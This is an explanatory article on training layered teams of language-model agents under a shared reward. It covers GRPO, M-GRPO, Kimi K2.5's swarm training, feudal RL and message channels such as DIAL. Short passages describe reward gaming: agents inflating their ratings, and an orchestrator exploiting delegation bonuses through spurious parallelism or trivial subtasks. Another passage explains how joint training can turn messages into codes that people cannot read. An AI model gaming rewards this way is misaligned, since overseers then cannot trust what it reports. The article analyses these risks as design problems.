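# Training layered AI agents together under one loss: gains, credit assignment, interpretability and oversight

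## What it means to train layered agents under one loss

A layered agent system divides a task between AI agents at different levels. An upper agent plans the work and assigns parts of it to lower agents, which carry them out and report back. Developers can build and test each layer separately, or they can train the layers together, adjusting all of them to improve the final result. Researchers have tried versions of joint training since the early 1990s, and since about 2025 they have applied it to teams of language models.

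The definitions use one example. A user asks which river carries more water to the sea, the Rhône or the Loire. A planner splits this into two questions, one for each river. A searcher looks up the answers on the web and returns a short report on each. The planner combines the two reports into a final answer.

An agent here is a program that takes in information and chooses an output that affects what happens next, such as a web search or a message to another agent. The planner and the searcher each run on a language model, a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A neural network computes its output from its input using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. A layer is a level in the chain of delegation, so the planner is the upper layer and the searcher is the lower one.

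A loss is a number that measures how bad a result is. A shared loss is a single loss computed from the final result, and training tries to lower it by adjusting every trained layer. If the number measures how good the result is instead, it is a shared reward, and training tries to raise it. In the river example, the reward could be 1 if the final answer names the right river and 0 otherwise, with no separate scores for the smaller questions or the searcher's reports.

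### Two meanings of "end-to-end"

Researchers call this kind of training end-to-end, but they use the term for two different procedures. The difference concerns the gradient of the loss, which is a list with one entry for each weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Training moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then computes the gradient again. The usual method for computing it, backpropagation, starts from the loss and works backwards through the calculation one operation at a time. This works only if a small change in any number along the way produces a small change in the numbers that follow.

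If the searcher sent the planner a list of numbers instead of a sentence, backpropagation could run from the final loss through the planner and the message into the searcher. It would calculate exactly how a small change to each number in the message would affect the loss, and the searcher's weights could be adjusted accordingly. In this sense of end-to-end, the two agents are trained as a single calculation.

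That calculation fails when the agents communicate in sentences. A language model picks each token at random from a set of probabilities, and a token can't be changed by a small amount, so the gradient stops at the message. Training can still use one final reward for both agents, but each agent must learn from its own choices and the score that followed. This is the other sense of "end-to-end", and it covers most current teams of language models.

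*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compares both versions on small cooperative puzzles. In the first, each agent learns by trial and error which message to send, and training is end-to-end within an agent but not across agents. In the second, agents exchange noisy, real-valued messages during training, and gradients flow from the receiver back to the sender. After training, the system rounds each message to discrete symbols. The second method gives the sender far more to learn from, because trial and error yields an error signal only for the message the agent sent, whereas the gradient from the receiver has an entry for every component of the message.

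Agents described as trained "end to end" do not always share one loss. *MultiAgent-OPD* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for training a leader, searchers and an answerer, but each role learns from a different signal. The leader learns from the team's success, the answerer from whether its candidate answer is correct, and the searchers from a separate, frozen model that scores their text token by token. Sun, Zhao and colleagues add these scores because they consider a final answer only indirect feedback for the lower agents.

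### How agents learn from a final reward alone

The standard technique where no gradient can cross the message is the policy gradient. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its outputs; for a language model, it is the probability that the model gives to each possible text. Write *x* for the user's question, *q* for the planner's smaller questions, *s* for the searcher's reports and *y* for the final answer. One attempt at the task then has the probability

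P(attempt) = π_planner(q | x) × π_searcher(s | q) × π_planner(y | x, q, s),

where π(a | b) means the probability of producing text *a* after reading text *b*. Training aims to raise the expected reward, which is the sum, over all possible attempts, of each attempt's probability times its reward *R*. The weights affect only the probabilities. A rule of calculus, ∇P = P · ∇log P (with ∇ standing for "gradient of"), turns the gradient of that sum into an average:

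∇(expected reward) = average of [ R × ∇log P(attempt) ].

A trainer can estimate this average by running the system many times. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the expression splits into one term for each agent. The searcher's term is R × ∇log π_searcher(s | q), which involves only the searcher's own weights and text, so no gradient has to flow back through the planner. *NeuroMAS* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula, known as REINFORCE, to whole layers of language-model agents. Every agent receives the same final reward, and each updates its own weights according to the probability of what it wrote.

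In practice trainers replace the raw reward with an advantage, the reward minus a baseline that stands for the result one would have expected. Attempts that beat the baseline become more likely and attempts that fall short become less likely. Most of the language-model teams discussed here take the baseline from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the developers of DeepSeekMath introduced in 2024 and which, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts, DeepSeek-R1 later applied at larger scale. GRPO runs the system several times on the same question and computes, for attempt *i*,

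advantage of *i* = (reward of *i* − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group.

In an invented example, four attempts at the river question earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and each reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes every token that the planner and searcher wrote in the first two attempts more likely, and every token they wrote in the last two less likely. (The standard deviation here is calculated by dividing by the number of attempts, four. Dividing by one fewer, which is also common, gives advantages of about ±0.87.) If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and each failure's about −0.58, so a success gets more weight when it is rare. If all four had succeeded, every advantage would be zero and the system would learn nothing from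 the group. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in this case.

In the worked example, both agents receive the same advantage regardless of what each of them did. This makes training simple but has well-known faults as a way of dividing credit. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach at a large scale. A chief executive agent can hire up to eight specialists, and every token that any of these agents writes receives one collective advantage. Each agent trains only on text it wrote; messages from other agents enter as context and carry no loss.

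### One set of weights or several

The planner and the searcher could be separate models, or one model that runs twice with different instructions, which researchers call parameter sharing. Foerster and colleagues used parameter sharing in 2016. One network controlled all their agents, which behaved differently because each received different observations and its own index number as input. Zarov and colleagues do the same with a language model of 120 billion weights. Their specialists differ only in context, which consists of the role description that the chief executive agent writes for each of them and whatever each has read and done since.

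Separate weights give agents more room to specialise and let developers run them on different machines. In *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) train a planner and a search agent, much like those in the river example, as two models on separate servers, which exchange rewards through a shared database. As a cheaper compromise between shared and separate weights, developers can keep one large model frozen and train a small add-on, called an adapter, for each role.

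It is unsettled whether shared or separate weights work better. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of team on mathematics and programming, once with a shared adapter and once with an adapter for each type of role. Separate adapters learned faster and usually reached higher peak performance. The researchers traced the shared adapter's slower learning to the way the loss was averaged, which gave roles with short outputs too much influence on the shared gradient. When they corrected the weighting, the shared adapter matched the separate ones in both speed and peak performance. *MetaAgent-X* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for a designer and an executor, with a shared policy ahead of separate ones on two sets of competition mathematics problems. Zeng and colleagues ran each configuration only once, on models of at most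 4 billion weights, so their ranking may well not carry over to other teams.

The choice of weights is independent of the choice of reward, and published systems combine the two in several ways.

| System | Weights | What the lower agents learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Zarov and colleagues | One model for all agents | The collective reward |
| Sun and colleagues | One model for three roles | Token scores from a frozen teacher (searchers); correctness of the candidate answer (answerer) |
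| Lu and colleagues | Frozen model, one adapter per agent | The final reward |
| Hong and colleagues | Two separate models | A mixture: 40% the correctness of the final answer, 50% a language model's rating of the subtask, 10% format |

The last row shows that agents can share a reward only in part. Hong and colleagues' search agent gets less than half its reward from the common result. They argue that giving that result more weight would make the training signal noisy, because a search agent can do its work well in an attempt that fails for other reasons.

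### Layered and flat teams

A team is layered if some agents set tasks for others, and flat if all agents have equal standing. The agents of Foerster and colleagues form flat teams, as do several models debating as equals. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys the forms of team in use and finds that real products typically combine two or three of them, such as a central agent that directs a swarm of near-identical workers.

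Training can also change how layered a team is. In the organisations of Zarov and colleagues, a chief executive agent decides whom to hire and for what. During training on large software projects, the share of hires with a lead role rose from about 1% to 11%, and these leads became the main hubs of information in their teams. The designers had fixed the top of the hierarchy, but this middle layer emerged because training rewarded it.

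"Flat" has another meaning in the hierarchical learning literature, where a flat policy is a single agent that chooses one small action at a time without a longer-range subgoal.

### From feudal managers to language-model teams

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993), an early landmark of layered learning, rests on a principle opposed to the shared loss. It describes a hierarchy of managers, each of which sets tasks for the managers below it and rewards or punishes them. Under the central rule, reward hiding, a lower manager is rewarded for doing what its superior ordered, whether or not the order served the superior's own goal. If it disobeys and happens to achieve the higher goal, it gets no reward. Under a companion rule, information hiding, a worker does not see what task its manager was given, and the top manager does not see how the middle level carried out its command.

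The river example shows how much the feudal rule differs from a shared loss. Suppose the planner mistakenly asks for the length of each river instead of its flow. The searcher reports both lengths correctly, and the final answer is wrong. The feudal rule gives the searcher full reward because it answered the question it received, whereas a shared loss gives it the same penalty as the planner. Now suppose the searcher ignores the question about length and returns the flow figures, and the final answer is right. The feudal rule withholds the reward, while a shared loss reinforces the searcher for disregarding its instructions.

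Dayan and Hinton tested the idea on a maze of 32 by 32 squares. They divided the maze into quarters, and each quarter into quarters again, with a manager for every region at every level. A manager could order a move north, south, east or west, or a search for the goal within the current region. The feudal system was slower at first than a learner without a hierarchy, because it wasted many steps on impossible orders. Later it found the goal much faster, because it could send the agent straight to a distant part of the maze. The results were much the same after they moved the goal. They warned that they had made little effort to tune either system, and acknowledged the drawback that each worker must learn to fulfil every order its manager might give, useful or not.

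They also mention an early approach related to the shared loss. In one of two systems that Jameson built independently in 1992, an upper and a lower agent received the same reward from the world. Jameson gave the lower agent an additional objective: to make its prediction of future reward depend significantly on the upper agent's output. With a common reward alone, a lower agent could ignore the upper one.

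Deep neural networks revived the subject in the late 2010s. Some researchers trained a controller together with the lower-level skills it switches between. In another design, FeUdal Networks, the manager issues its goals as vectors. Work on language models is very recent. Zhang's timeline of representative methods starts in the last quarter of 2024, and nearly all of its entries fall within eighteen months. Not all of these systems train every layer. Kimi's agent swarm, for example, trains the upper agent and freezes the rest.

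### One agent or several

When one loss trains every layer, it is no longer obvious that the system contains more than one agent. The same mathematics can describe one agent or several. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places a planner and an executor inside one language model. At each step, the model writes down whether to keep its current subgoal, what the subgoal is, and which action to take. The probability of an attempt splits into planning terms and acting terms, just as it does for the planner and the searcher, yet most people would call the result one agent that makes plans. Lu and colleagues start with several agents and reach a similar view. They treat the texts that pass between their agents as the hidden state of a large network, and with the intermediate layers removed, their system reduces to a single language model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

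Agents that share a goal can still be separate agents. In the standard formal model of cooperation, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, all agents have the same reward by definition, but they count as several because each acts on its own observations. By that criterion, the planner and the searcher are two agents, since the searcher sees only the smaller question. The specialists of Zarov and colleagues are harder to classify because each has its own context but can read any teammate's complete record.

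Another criterion is whether a layer still works when someone replaces its partner, and Zeng and colleagues found mixed results. In one of their teams, a generator writes solutions and an evaluator accepts them or sends them back. Joint training taught the evaluator to return attempts that had run out of space, and taught the generator to finish an attempt mainly when it was likely to be right and otherwise to complete it on the next turn. A generator trained this way is of little use without an evaluator that returns its unfinished work. In their other two teams, a model trained alone could fill every role and match or outperform the jointly trained agents.

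Two systems with the same diagram can therefore differ in whether the searcher works with any competent planner or only with the one it trained beside. Testing the searcher alone is informative in the first case but may reveal little about how the pair will behave in the second.

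## Deciding which layers to train together

Which weights developers let change during training largely determines whether a searcher can work with any competent planner. Developers can train each layer separately, train only the upper agent while the lower agents' weights stay fixed, or train both layers on the final result, either in turn or at the same time.

### Four training schedules

Separate training gives every layer its own task and its own score. In the river example, developers could train the searcher on factual questions with known answers, and the planner on comparisons for which they supply correct reports. They can then test each agent alone, replace one without retraining the other, and trace most failures to one of the two. But the planner is hard to score separately, because developers often can't tell whether it split a question well until they see the final answer. A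 planner trained only on correct reports also has no reason to learn to doubt a wrong one.

When developers train only the upper agent, the planner learns from the final reward while the searcher's weights stay fixed, or "frozen". Because the searcher's weaknesses stay the same, the planner can learn which questions the searcher handles badly and word its requests accordingly. This schedule also saves memory because developers compute gradients for only one layer, although they still have to run the searcher in every attempt. However, the searcher's skill limits the gains, because if the planner finds a better way to divide questions that relies on something the searcher does poorly, training won't improve the searcher.

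With alternating updates, developers train the planner while the searcher is frozen, then freeze the planner and train the searcher, and repeat. Both agents improve, and each learns while the other stays fixed. But each attempt at the task trains only one agent, so giving both as many updates as they would get from training together takes twice as many attempts. Developers must also decide how long to train each agent before switching and which to train first.

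Training all layers at once lets every agent learn from every attempt. It also lets the agents develop habits that help only in combination, such as a shorthand that the planner uses in its requests and the searcher learns to expand. But developers find it harder to tell which agent caused a success or a failure, and each agent has to adapt to partners that are also changing.

### The moving-target problem

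An agent that learns by trial and error estimates how well each of its choices works. Its estimates hold only while the rest of the system behaves as it did when the agent gathered the evidence. If the planner and the searcher both learn, each makes the other's evidence out of date.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. The planner can ask many narrow questions or a few broad ones. The searcher can skim the first page of results or read several pages in full. Narrow questions combined with full reading do badly because the searcher runs out of time. The chances of a correct final answer are:

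| | Searcher skims | Searcher reads in full |
|---|---|---|
| Planner asks narrow questions | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Planner asks broad questions | 0.3 | 0.9 |

At first the planner asks narrow questions half the time and the searcher skims 80% of the time, which gives a success rate of 0.53. With this searcher, narrow questions succeed at a rate of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64 and broad ones at 0.42, so the planner should move towards narrow questions. With this planner, skimming succeeds at a rate of 0.50 and full reading at 0.65, so the searcher should move towards full reading. Each change would raise the success rate if the other agent stayed the same. But if both agents change completely, the planner asks only narrow questions, the searcher always reads in full, and the success rate falls to 0.40.

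Let Δp be the change in the probability of a narrow question and Δs the change in the probability of skimming. The change in the success rate is then

0.22·Δp − 0.15·Δs + 0.9·Δp·Δs.

Each agent can estimate its own term from its own experience. The third term, the product, depends on what both agents do together, and it causes the fall. With Δp = +0.5 and Δs = −0.8, the first two terms add 0.23 and the third subtracts 0.36. If each probability moves by only five percentage points, the third term almost disappears and the success rate rises by about 0.016. Whenever agents share a reward, their updates together form the gradient of a single function, so sufficiently small steps based on accurate, current estimates improve the result. Agents with opposed rewards have no such guarantee, and their updates can cycle. Under a shared reward, the moving target therefore does most harm when agents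 take large steps or learn from attempts recorded before their partner changed.

Alternating updates prevent the collision, but they can leave the pair stuck with a mediocre combination, depending on which agent learns first. If the planner learns first, it settles on narrow questions. The searcher then learns to skim, which suits narrow questions best, and the pair stops at 0.70 because neither agent can improve by changing alone. If the searcher learns first, it settles on full reading, the planner responds with broad questions, and the pair reaches 0.90. Training only the planner would have ended at 0.64.

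Trainers limit the damage mainly by restricting how far one batch can move an agent. Hong and colleagues clip the ratio between the new and old probability of an output, which removes the incentive to push the probability further once the ratio reaches a set limit. The training rule behind Kimi K2.5, a language model from Moonshot AI, drops the gradient of any token whose probability has left a fixed band since the model generated it. Both rules measure an agent's drift from its own earlier behaviour but don't correct for its partner's drift, so training still needs fresh attempts. GRPO helps a little because its baseline adjusts as the partner changes, as long as all attempts in the group ran on the same weights.

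### Training both layers with M-GRPO

Hong and colleagues directly compare joint training with training the upper agent alone. Their method, M-GRPO, published in November 2025, applies GRPO separately to a planner and a search agent. Both start as copies of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. The planner has a tool for logical and mathematical reasoning and decides when to delegate. The search agent can search the web and visit pages.

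The planner's reward is 90% the correctness of the final answer and 10% valid formatting. The search agent's reward combines the final result with a rating of its own work. Either agent earns zero for an answer in an invalid format, because a badly formed message would break the next step in a real product. Hong and colleagues limit the weight of the search agent's rating because the agent could otherwise learn to improve its ratings without helping the team.

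The planner calls the search agent a different number of times in each attempt, which makes it awkward to assemble batches of a fixed size. Eight attempts at one question always produce eight records of the planner's work, but they might produce ten or fifty records of the search agent's work. Hong and colleagues choose a number of calls that about 99% of attempts will not exceed, which is eight in their experiments. They randomly duplicate records from attempts with fewer calls and randomly drop records from attempts with more, so that each attempt has eight. Every question then yields 8 × 8 = 64 records for the search agent, which form a single group for calculating its advantages.

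The rule weights attempts equally in the search agent's training, but it weights individual calls unequally. Each call in a two-call attempt appears about four times in the batch, while each call in an eight-call attempt appears once. The pooled mean also compares reports on different subtasks. A decent answer to a hard question may get a negative advantage because the search agent's other questions were easy.

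Training had two stages. In the first, both agents trained on simple questions until they could reliably produce output in a valid format. In the second, they trained on harder questions, chosen because the same team with untrained models rarely answered them. For the comparison, Hong and colleagues froze the search agent only in the second stage, so that it could already produce valid output and the results would reflect the quality of its work. They tested the systems every 25 training steps on three sets of web research and assistant tasks: GAIA, XBench-DeepSearch and WebWalkerQA.

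Joint training did better than training the planner alone on all three sets throughout the second stage. A single agent that did all the work itself with the search agent's tools earned the lowest training reward of the three. These results favour joint training, but its advantage is hard to quantify. Hong and colleagues present the results as curves, with no table of scores. They average each point over three test runs, which reduces the effect of chance in testing but doesn't show how much the outcome would vary if they repeated the training. Joint training also updates two models instead of one, so it takes more computation for the same number of training steps.

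Another experiment compared two versions of the software. The earlier version trained on data from outdated versions of the agents and did not align their records. The later version aligned the records and kept training closer to the agents' current behaviour, and its agents earned higher rewards. This fits the argument that stale data causes much of the harm when the training target moves, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of fresher data from the effect of aligning the records.

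### Training only the upper layer in Kimi K2.5

Moonshot AI made the opposite choice for a much larger system. Its Kimi K2.5 model has about a trillion weights, with 32 billion active for each token. In a mode called Agent Swarm, an upper agent (the "orchestrator") creates lower agents as it needs them, gives each a role and a subtask, and runs many at once. The mode allows up to 100 lower agents and 1,500 tool calls, according to Kimi's announcement.

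The Kimi Team's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), confirms that only the upper agent learns. The lower agents run on fixed checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through its training. The upper agent receives a lower agent's output as an observation, as it would a web page, and that output does not count toward the loss. A help page, Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, compares the arrangement to a football team in which only the coach trains. The lower agents' checkpoints do, however, come from a model that has already learned a great deal.

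The Kimi Team give two reasons for freezing the lower agents: credit is hard to assign, and training is unstable. They point out that the final answer can be correct even if some lower agents did badly, or wrong even if some did well. With up to 100 lower agents, a reward for the final answer is weak evidence of how well any one of them did. Freezing avoids this problem because only the upper agent needs credit. It also addresses the instability, because the lower agents change only when the developers replace them. The developers begin training with small lower agents, which take less compute to run, and later switch to larger ones.

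Freezing the lower agents doesn't make the upper agent's own task easy to learn. The Kimi Team call their method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning, and they train the upper agent on the reward

r = r_perf + λ1·r_parallel + λ2·r_finish.

The first term, r_perf, measures the success and quality of the final result. The second, r_parallel, rewards the upper agent for creating lower agents, to prevent what the Kimi Team call serial collapse, in which the upper agent stops delegating and does everything itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that an upper agent answers 50% of questions correctly when it works alone but only 30% when it delegates, because its instructions are still poor. Reinforcement learning would make delegation rarer, and the agent would never get the practice it needs. If delegating adds a bonus of 0.3, its average reward becomes 0.6, compared with 0.5 for working alone,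 so the agent keeps trying. With practice, it might succeed 70% of the time when it delegates, which is better than working alone even without the bonus.

An upper agent that earns a bonus for creating lower agents can collect it by creating many of them without dividing the task sensibly. The Kimi Team call this spurious parallelism. The third term, r_finish, counters it by rewarding subtasks that lower agents complete. The upper agent could exploit this term too, by handing out trivial subtasks that are certain to be completed.

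Both extra terms must therefore be removed eventually. Suppose that, on an easy question, the agent succeeds 90% of the time alone and 80% of the time when it delegates. With the same invented bonus of 0.3, delegating would earn an average reward of 1.1, compared with 0.9 for working alone, so training would favour the worse method. The Kimi Team gradually reduce λ1 and λ2 to zero during training, so by the end only the final result counts. As training progressed, both accuracy and the number of lower agents working in parallel rose.

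The main text of the report gives no values for λ1 and λ2, no schedule for reducing them, and no formulas for the two terms they multiply. It also argues for freezing the lower agents without reporting an experiment in which they learn too. Zhang calls K2.5 the most openly documented industrial system with a trained upper agent, and the only one in that survey whose developers publicly say they trained that agent by reinforcement learning, but finds the published details insufficient to reproduce the training. Moonshot has kept the method for later products. Kimi's *Agent Swarm* page, which directs users to the newer K3 Swarm model, still names the method and lists a higher maximum of 300 lower agents and 4,000 steps.

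M-GRPO and K2.5 don't contradict each other. Hong and colleagues used one kind of lower agent, a search agent, and called it no more than about eight times per attempt. They also rated each call separately, and this rating supplied half of the search agent's reward. These conditions ease the credit assignment problem that the Kimi Team wanted to avoid. The experiment shows that joint training can help a small team whose lower agents also receive local feedback, but not whether it would help 100 lower agents that learned from the final answer alone.

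### Whether the layers themselves help

The choice of schedule matters only if the layers are worth having, and researchers had doubts about this long before anyone built teams of language models. In a task where an agent sees the complete state of its world, a flat policy, without subgoals, can already be optimal, so a hierarchy can't represent any better behaviour. Yet hierarchical systems solved some simulated robot tasks on which flat ones made almost no progress. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) investigated the reason in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*

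The experiments used four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a corridor or push blocks. In the standard hierarchical system, an upper agent picks a new target position every ten time steps and a lower agent moves the joints to reach it. Such a system might learn better because the upper agent faces fewer and more meaningful decisions. It might also explore better, because a robot that heads for a random position covers more ground than one that moves its joints at random.

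To test whether hierarchy makes learning easier, Nachum and colleagues trained a flat agent alongside the hierarchical one. The flat agent controlled the joints directly, but 30% of its training data came from the hierarchical agent's experience. If hierarchy did make learning easier, the flat agent should have performed worse even with this shared data. When it learned from rewards summed over several steps, which any flat agent can do, it performed about as well on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth.

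Nachum and colleagues then removed the hierarchy from data collection as well. One replacement used two flat agents, one pursuing the task and the other heading for random positions. Control switched between them at random, and each kept it for several steps at a time. Another replacement switched among five flat agents that all pursued the task. Each replacement matched the hierarchical system on three of the four tasks. They conclude that hierarchy helped mostly by improving exploration, and that simpler methods can explore nearly as well.

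In the study, merging the upper and lower agents into one network with separate outputs made the hierarchical system consistently worse, which favours separate weights, at least for small networks that control robots. In the best-performing hierarchical method, the lower agent learned from its distance to the position the upper agent had chosen rather than from the task reward, much as in Dayan and Hinton's feudal system. The experimenters had made this easy by expressing goals as coordinates, which suited these tasks well. They caution that other hierarchies and tasks might lead to different conclusions.

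In a team of language models, by contrast, no agent sees everything. A model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, and a long search fills that space with pages that are no longer useful. The Kimi Team argue that a swarm manages this space well because each lower agent keeps its own working notes and returns only the relevant results, so the upper agent's context stays short. The argument for a single agent assumes a fully observed world, so it does not rule out this benefit.

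The K2.5 results offer a way to estimate it. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web research questions, K2.5 scores 60.6% as a single agent and 78.4% as a swarm. But the single agent reaches 74.9% if it discards its accumulated history when the context fills up. This basic memory management recovers 14.3 of the 17.8 points, and the swarm adds the other 3.5. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many separate facts, the swarm scores 79.0% against 72.7% for a single agent. Apart from BrowseComp, the swarm's largest published accuracy gain over a single agent without memory management is from 41.6% to 58.3% on an internal test. Moonshot designed that test to stress coordination at very large scale.

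None of these comparisons gives the single agent the same amount of computation. The Kimi Team limit training and testing by what they call critical steps. For each stage, they add the upper agent's steps to those of the slowest lower agent, and then sum over all stages. If three lower agents take 10, 12 and 30 steps after one step by the upper agent, the stage counts as 31 critical steps, although the agents took 53 steps in total. Splitting the longest job between two agents, at 15 steps each, would reduce the count to 16 and leave the total unchanged. The measure therefore rewards the upper agent for saving time, as the Kimi Team intended. They report that the swarm reaches a given quality on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. But the measure leaves out most of the computation. On BrowseComp, Kimi's settings allow each lower agent up to 100 steps, so a stage in which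 ten of them reach the limit would count as 101 critical steps but take 1,001 steps in total.

The comparison by Hong and colleagues has the same weakness, because they trained the single agent on 32 processors and the two-agent team on 64. Zeng and colleagues found that a single trained model matched or outperformed the jointly trained agents in two of three team designs, which suggests that a single agent is worth testing fairly before adding layers. There is less evidence on whether a team should have a leader. Hong and colleagues chose a layered design partly because an earlier survey found that teams with a leader complete tasks nearly 10% faster than teams without one.

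### Returns to team size

Adding lower agents saves time only if it shortens the longest chain of work. Suppose a hypothetical 120-step research task divides evenly among any number of lower agents, and the upper agent needs one step to read each report. With five lower agents, the task takes 120 ÷ 5 + 5 = 29 steps. With ten it takes 22, but with twenty it takes 26, because the upper agent spends 20 of those steps reading. Real tasks divide less evenly, so adding agents may stop saving time sooner.

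*SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well language models direct teams of agents, reports two measures. The parallelism rate is the average number of lower agents running at once, and the parallelism gain is the time the work would take in sequence divided by the time it actually takes. Moonshot's K2.5 has the highest rate of the models tested, but its gain is no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has a slightly lower rate. This is consistent with K2.5 having learned to delegate readily while still leaving some of its agents waiting or repeating work. However, the two models differ in far more than how they learned to delegate, so this comparison can't show whether Moonshot's training method is responsible.

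### Choosing a schedule

The evidence supports starting with the simplest system and training another layer only when a particular kind of failure calls for it.

1. Build a single agent with the same tools, a sensible way of clearing its context, and as much total computation as the planned team would use. If it does as well as a team and speed isn't essential, there is no need for layers.
2. If a team does better, run it without further training and read a sample of its failures. Where the lower agents carry out clear requests badly and their work can be scored, train them separately on that work.
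3. Where competent lower agents receive poor requests, or the upper agent misuses their reports, freeze them and train the upper agent on the final result. This is also the safer choice for a large team whose individual members are hard to score. Any bonus for delegating should fade before training ends.
4. Consider joint training if failures remain because the layers don't suit each other, and if the lower agents can receive some feedback on their own work. First teach both layers to produce valid messages. Then use small updates and recent attempts, or alternate between the layers if training becomes unstable.
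5. Continue the upper-only version from the same starting point with the same computation, and repeat both runs at least a few times. Joint training is worth keeping if its advantage is larger than the variation between runs and justifies the loss of agents that can be tested and replaced separately.

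## Choosing what passes between the layers

Joint training can change how agents communicate as well as how well each one works. Before training, developers choose the channel that carries information between layers. The channel limits how much information one agent can send another, determines whether gradients can pass back through the messages, and affects whether a person can follow the exchange.

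### Text, symbols and vectors

Most teams of language models exchange text. The Qwen3 models, which many of these studies use, pick each token from a vocabulary of about 152,000. A token can therefore carry at most about 17 bits, each enough to answer one yes-or-no question, but a message can run to thousands of tokens. People can read the messages, and developers can replace either agent with a different model. Gradients cannot pass through sampled tokens, so the agents usually learn by policy gradient. *Control-Data Flow Separation* (2026) describes a method for developers without access to the weights, in which an optimiser uses feedback on the final result to rewrite the agents' prompts. Researchers call this a textual gradient, although it involves no mathematical gradient.

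In a discrete channel, the sender picks symbols from a small fixed set, such as "on" and "off". Each symbol from a set of *N* carries up to log₂ *N* bits, so a symbol from a set of 16 carries at most 4 bits. Training determines what each symbol means, so a person has to work out the code afterwards by comparing the symbols with what the sender saw and what the receiver did.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one internal vector of the Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights can hold as much information as 236 tokens of text. The proof assumes that concepts correspond to directions in the vector that can be added together. The estimate matches the roughly 4,060 bits that the vector would hold if each of its 2,560 numbers could take three distinguishable values. A receiver that has never learned to interpret the vector may extract much less.

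| Channel | Capacity | Can a gradient cross it? | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | About 17 bits per token, at any length | No, if the sender samples tokens | Yes, as long as the words keep their usual meaning |
| Discrete symbols | log₂ *N* bits per symbol | Only if training replaces them with continuous numbers | Only after someone works out the code |
| Vectors and other internal numbers | Potentially thousands of bits per vector | Yes, if both agents form one calculation | No |

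### A two-layer example

A system with two weights shows how a gradient passes through a message and why the message need not have a fixed meaning. The upper agent turns an input *x* into a message *m* = *w*·*x*. The lower agent turns the message into an output *y* = *v*·*m*. The loss is (*y* − *t*)², where *t* is the correct output.

Let *x* = 1, *w* = 0.5, *v* = 2 and *t* = 2. The message is 0.5, the output is 1 and the loss is also 1. Backpropagation finds the gradient for *w* in three steps:

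- The loss changes with the output at a rate of 2(*y* − *t*) = −2.
- The output changes with the message at a rate of *v* = 2, so the loss changes with the message at a rate of −4.
- The message changes with *w* at a rate of *x* = 1, so the gradient for *w* is −4.

A training step of size 0.1 changes *w* to 0.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9. The output rises to 1.8 and the loss falls to 0.04. The direction and size of the change in the upper agent's message came from a gradient calculated through the lower agent's weight, *v*. The change would have been the same if *v* had been frozen, because freezing a weight stops its own updates but lets gradients through.

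An upper agent could find the same slope by trial and error. With *w* = 0.6 the loss is 0.64, and with *w* = 0.4 it is 1.44, so the loss falls by 0.8 as *w* rises by 0.2, which is a slope of −4. This takes two extra attempts for one weight. A message of a thousand numbers would need about a thousand times as many, while backpropagation computes all the slopes in one pass. If the upper agent could send only 1 for a positive *w*·*x* and 0 otherwise, changing *w* from 0.5 to 0.6 would leave the message at 1, and the gradient would be zero.

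The loss is zero whenever *v*·*w* = 2. For an input of 1, a pair with *w* = 1 and *v* = 2 sends the message 1 and outputs 2, while a pair with *w* = −1 and *v* = −2 sends −1 and also outputs 2. Both pairs have zero loss, so which one training reaches depends on where it starts. An observer can't tell what the message means without knowing the lower agent's weight.

The two pairs are also incompatible. Combining the first upper agent with the second lower agent gives an output of −2 and a loss of 16, far worse than before training. Longer messages allow many more equivalent codes, because the upper agent can scramble its vector in any reversible way if the lower agent unscrambles it. Two language models start with a large advantage because their words already have shared meanings. But the shared loss does not reward them for keeping those meanings, so developers have to test what the messages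 mean after joint training.

### DIAL: continuous in training, discrete in use

Foerster and colleagues call their gradient-based method Differentiable Inter-Agent Learning (DIAL) and its trial-and-error alternative Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning (RIAL). DIAL combines the gradient that continuous messages allow with the simplicity of discrete ones.

In DIAL, each agent's network estimates how much reward each action will bring and outputs a number *m* for the message. During training, the system adds random noise with standard deviation σ to *m*, then applies the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The receiver uses the result to estimate the rewards of its own actions. Training passes the error in those estimates back through the message to adjust the sender's network. After training, the system sends 1 if *m* is positive and 0 otherwise.

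Training with noise prepares the agents for the rounding. Foerster and colleagues mostly set σ to 2. If a sender signals "yes" with *m* = 0.5, the noisy value is positive only about 60% of the time, and the receiver learns little from it. With *m* = 6, it is positive 99.9% of the time. The sender can therefore improve the result by pushing its messages far from zero, where rounding hardly changes them. Without noise, the messages clustered around the middle of the range, where fine differences carry information that rounding destroys. Foerster and colleagues estimate that when σ is above 2, only two values can be distinguished, so the training channel is roughly as narrow as the one-bit channel it replaces.

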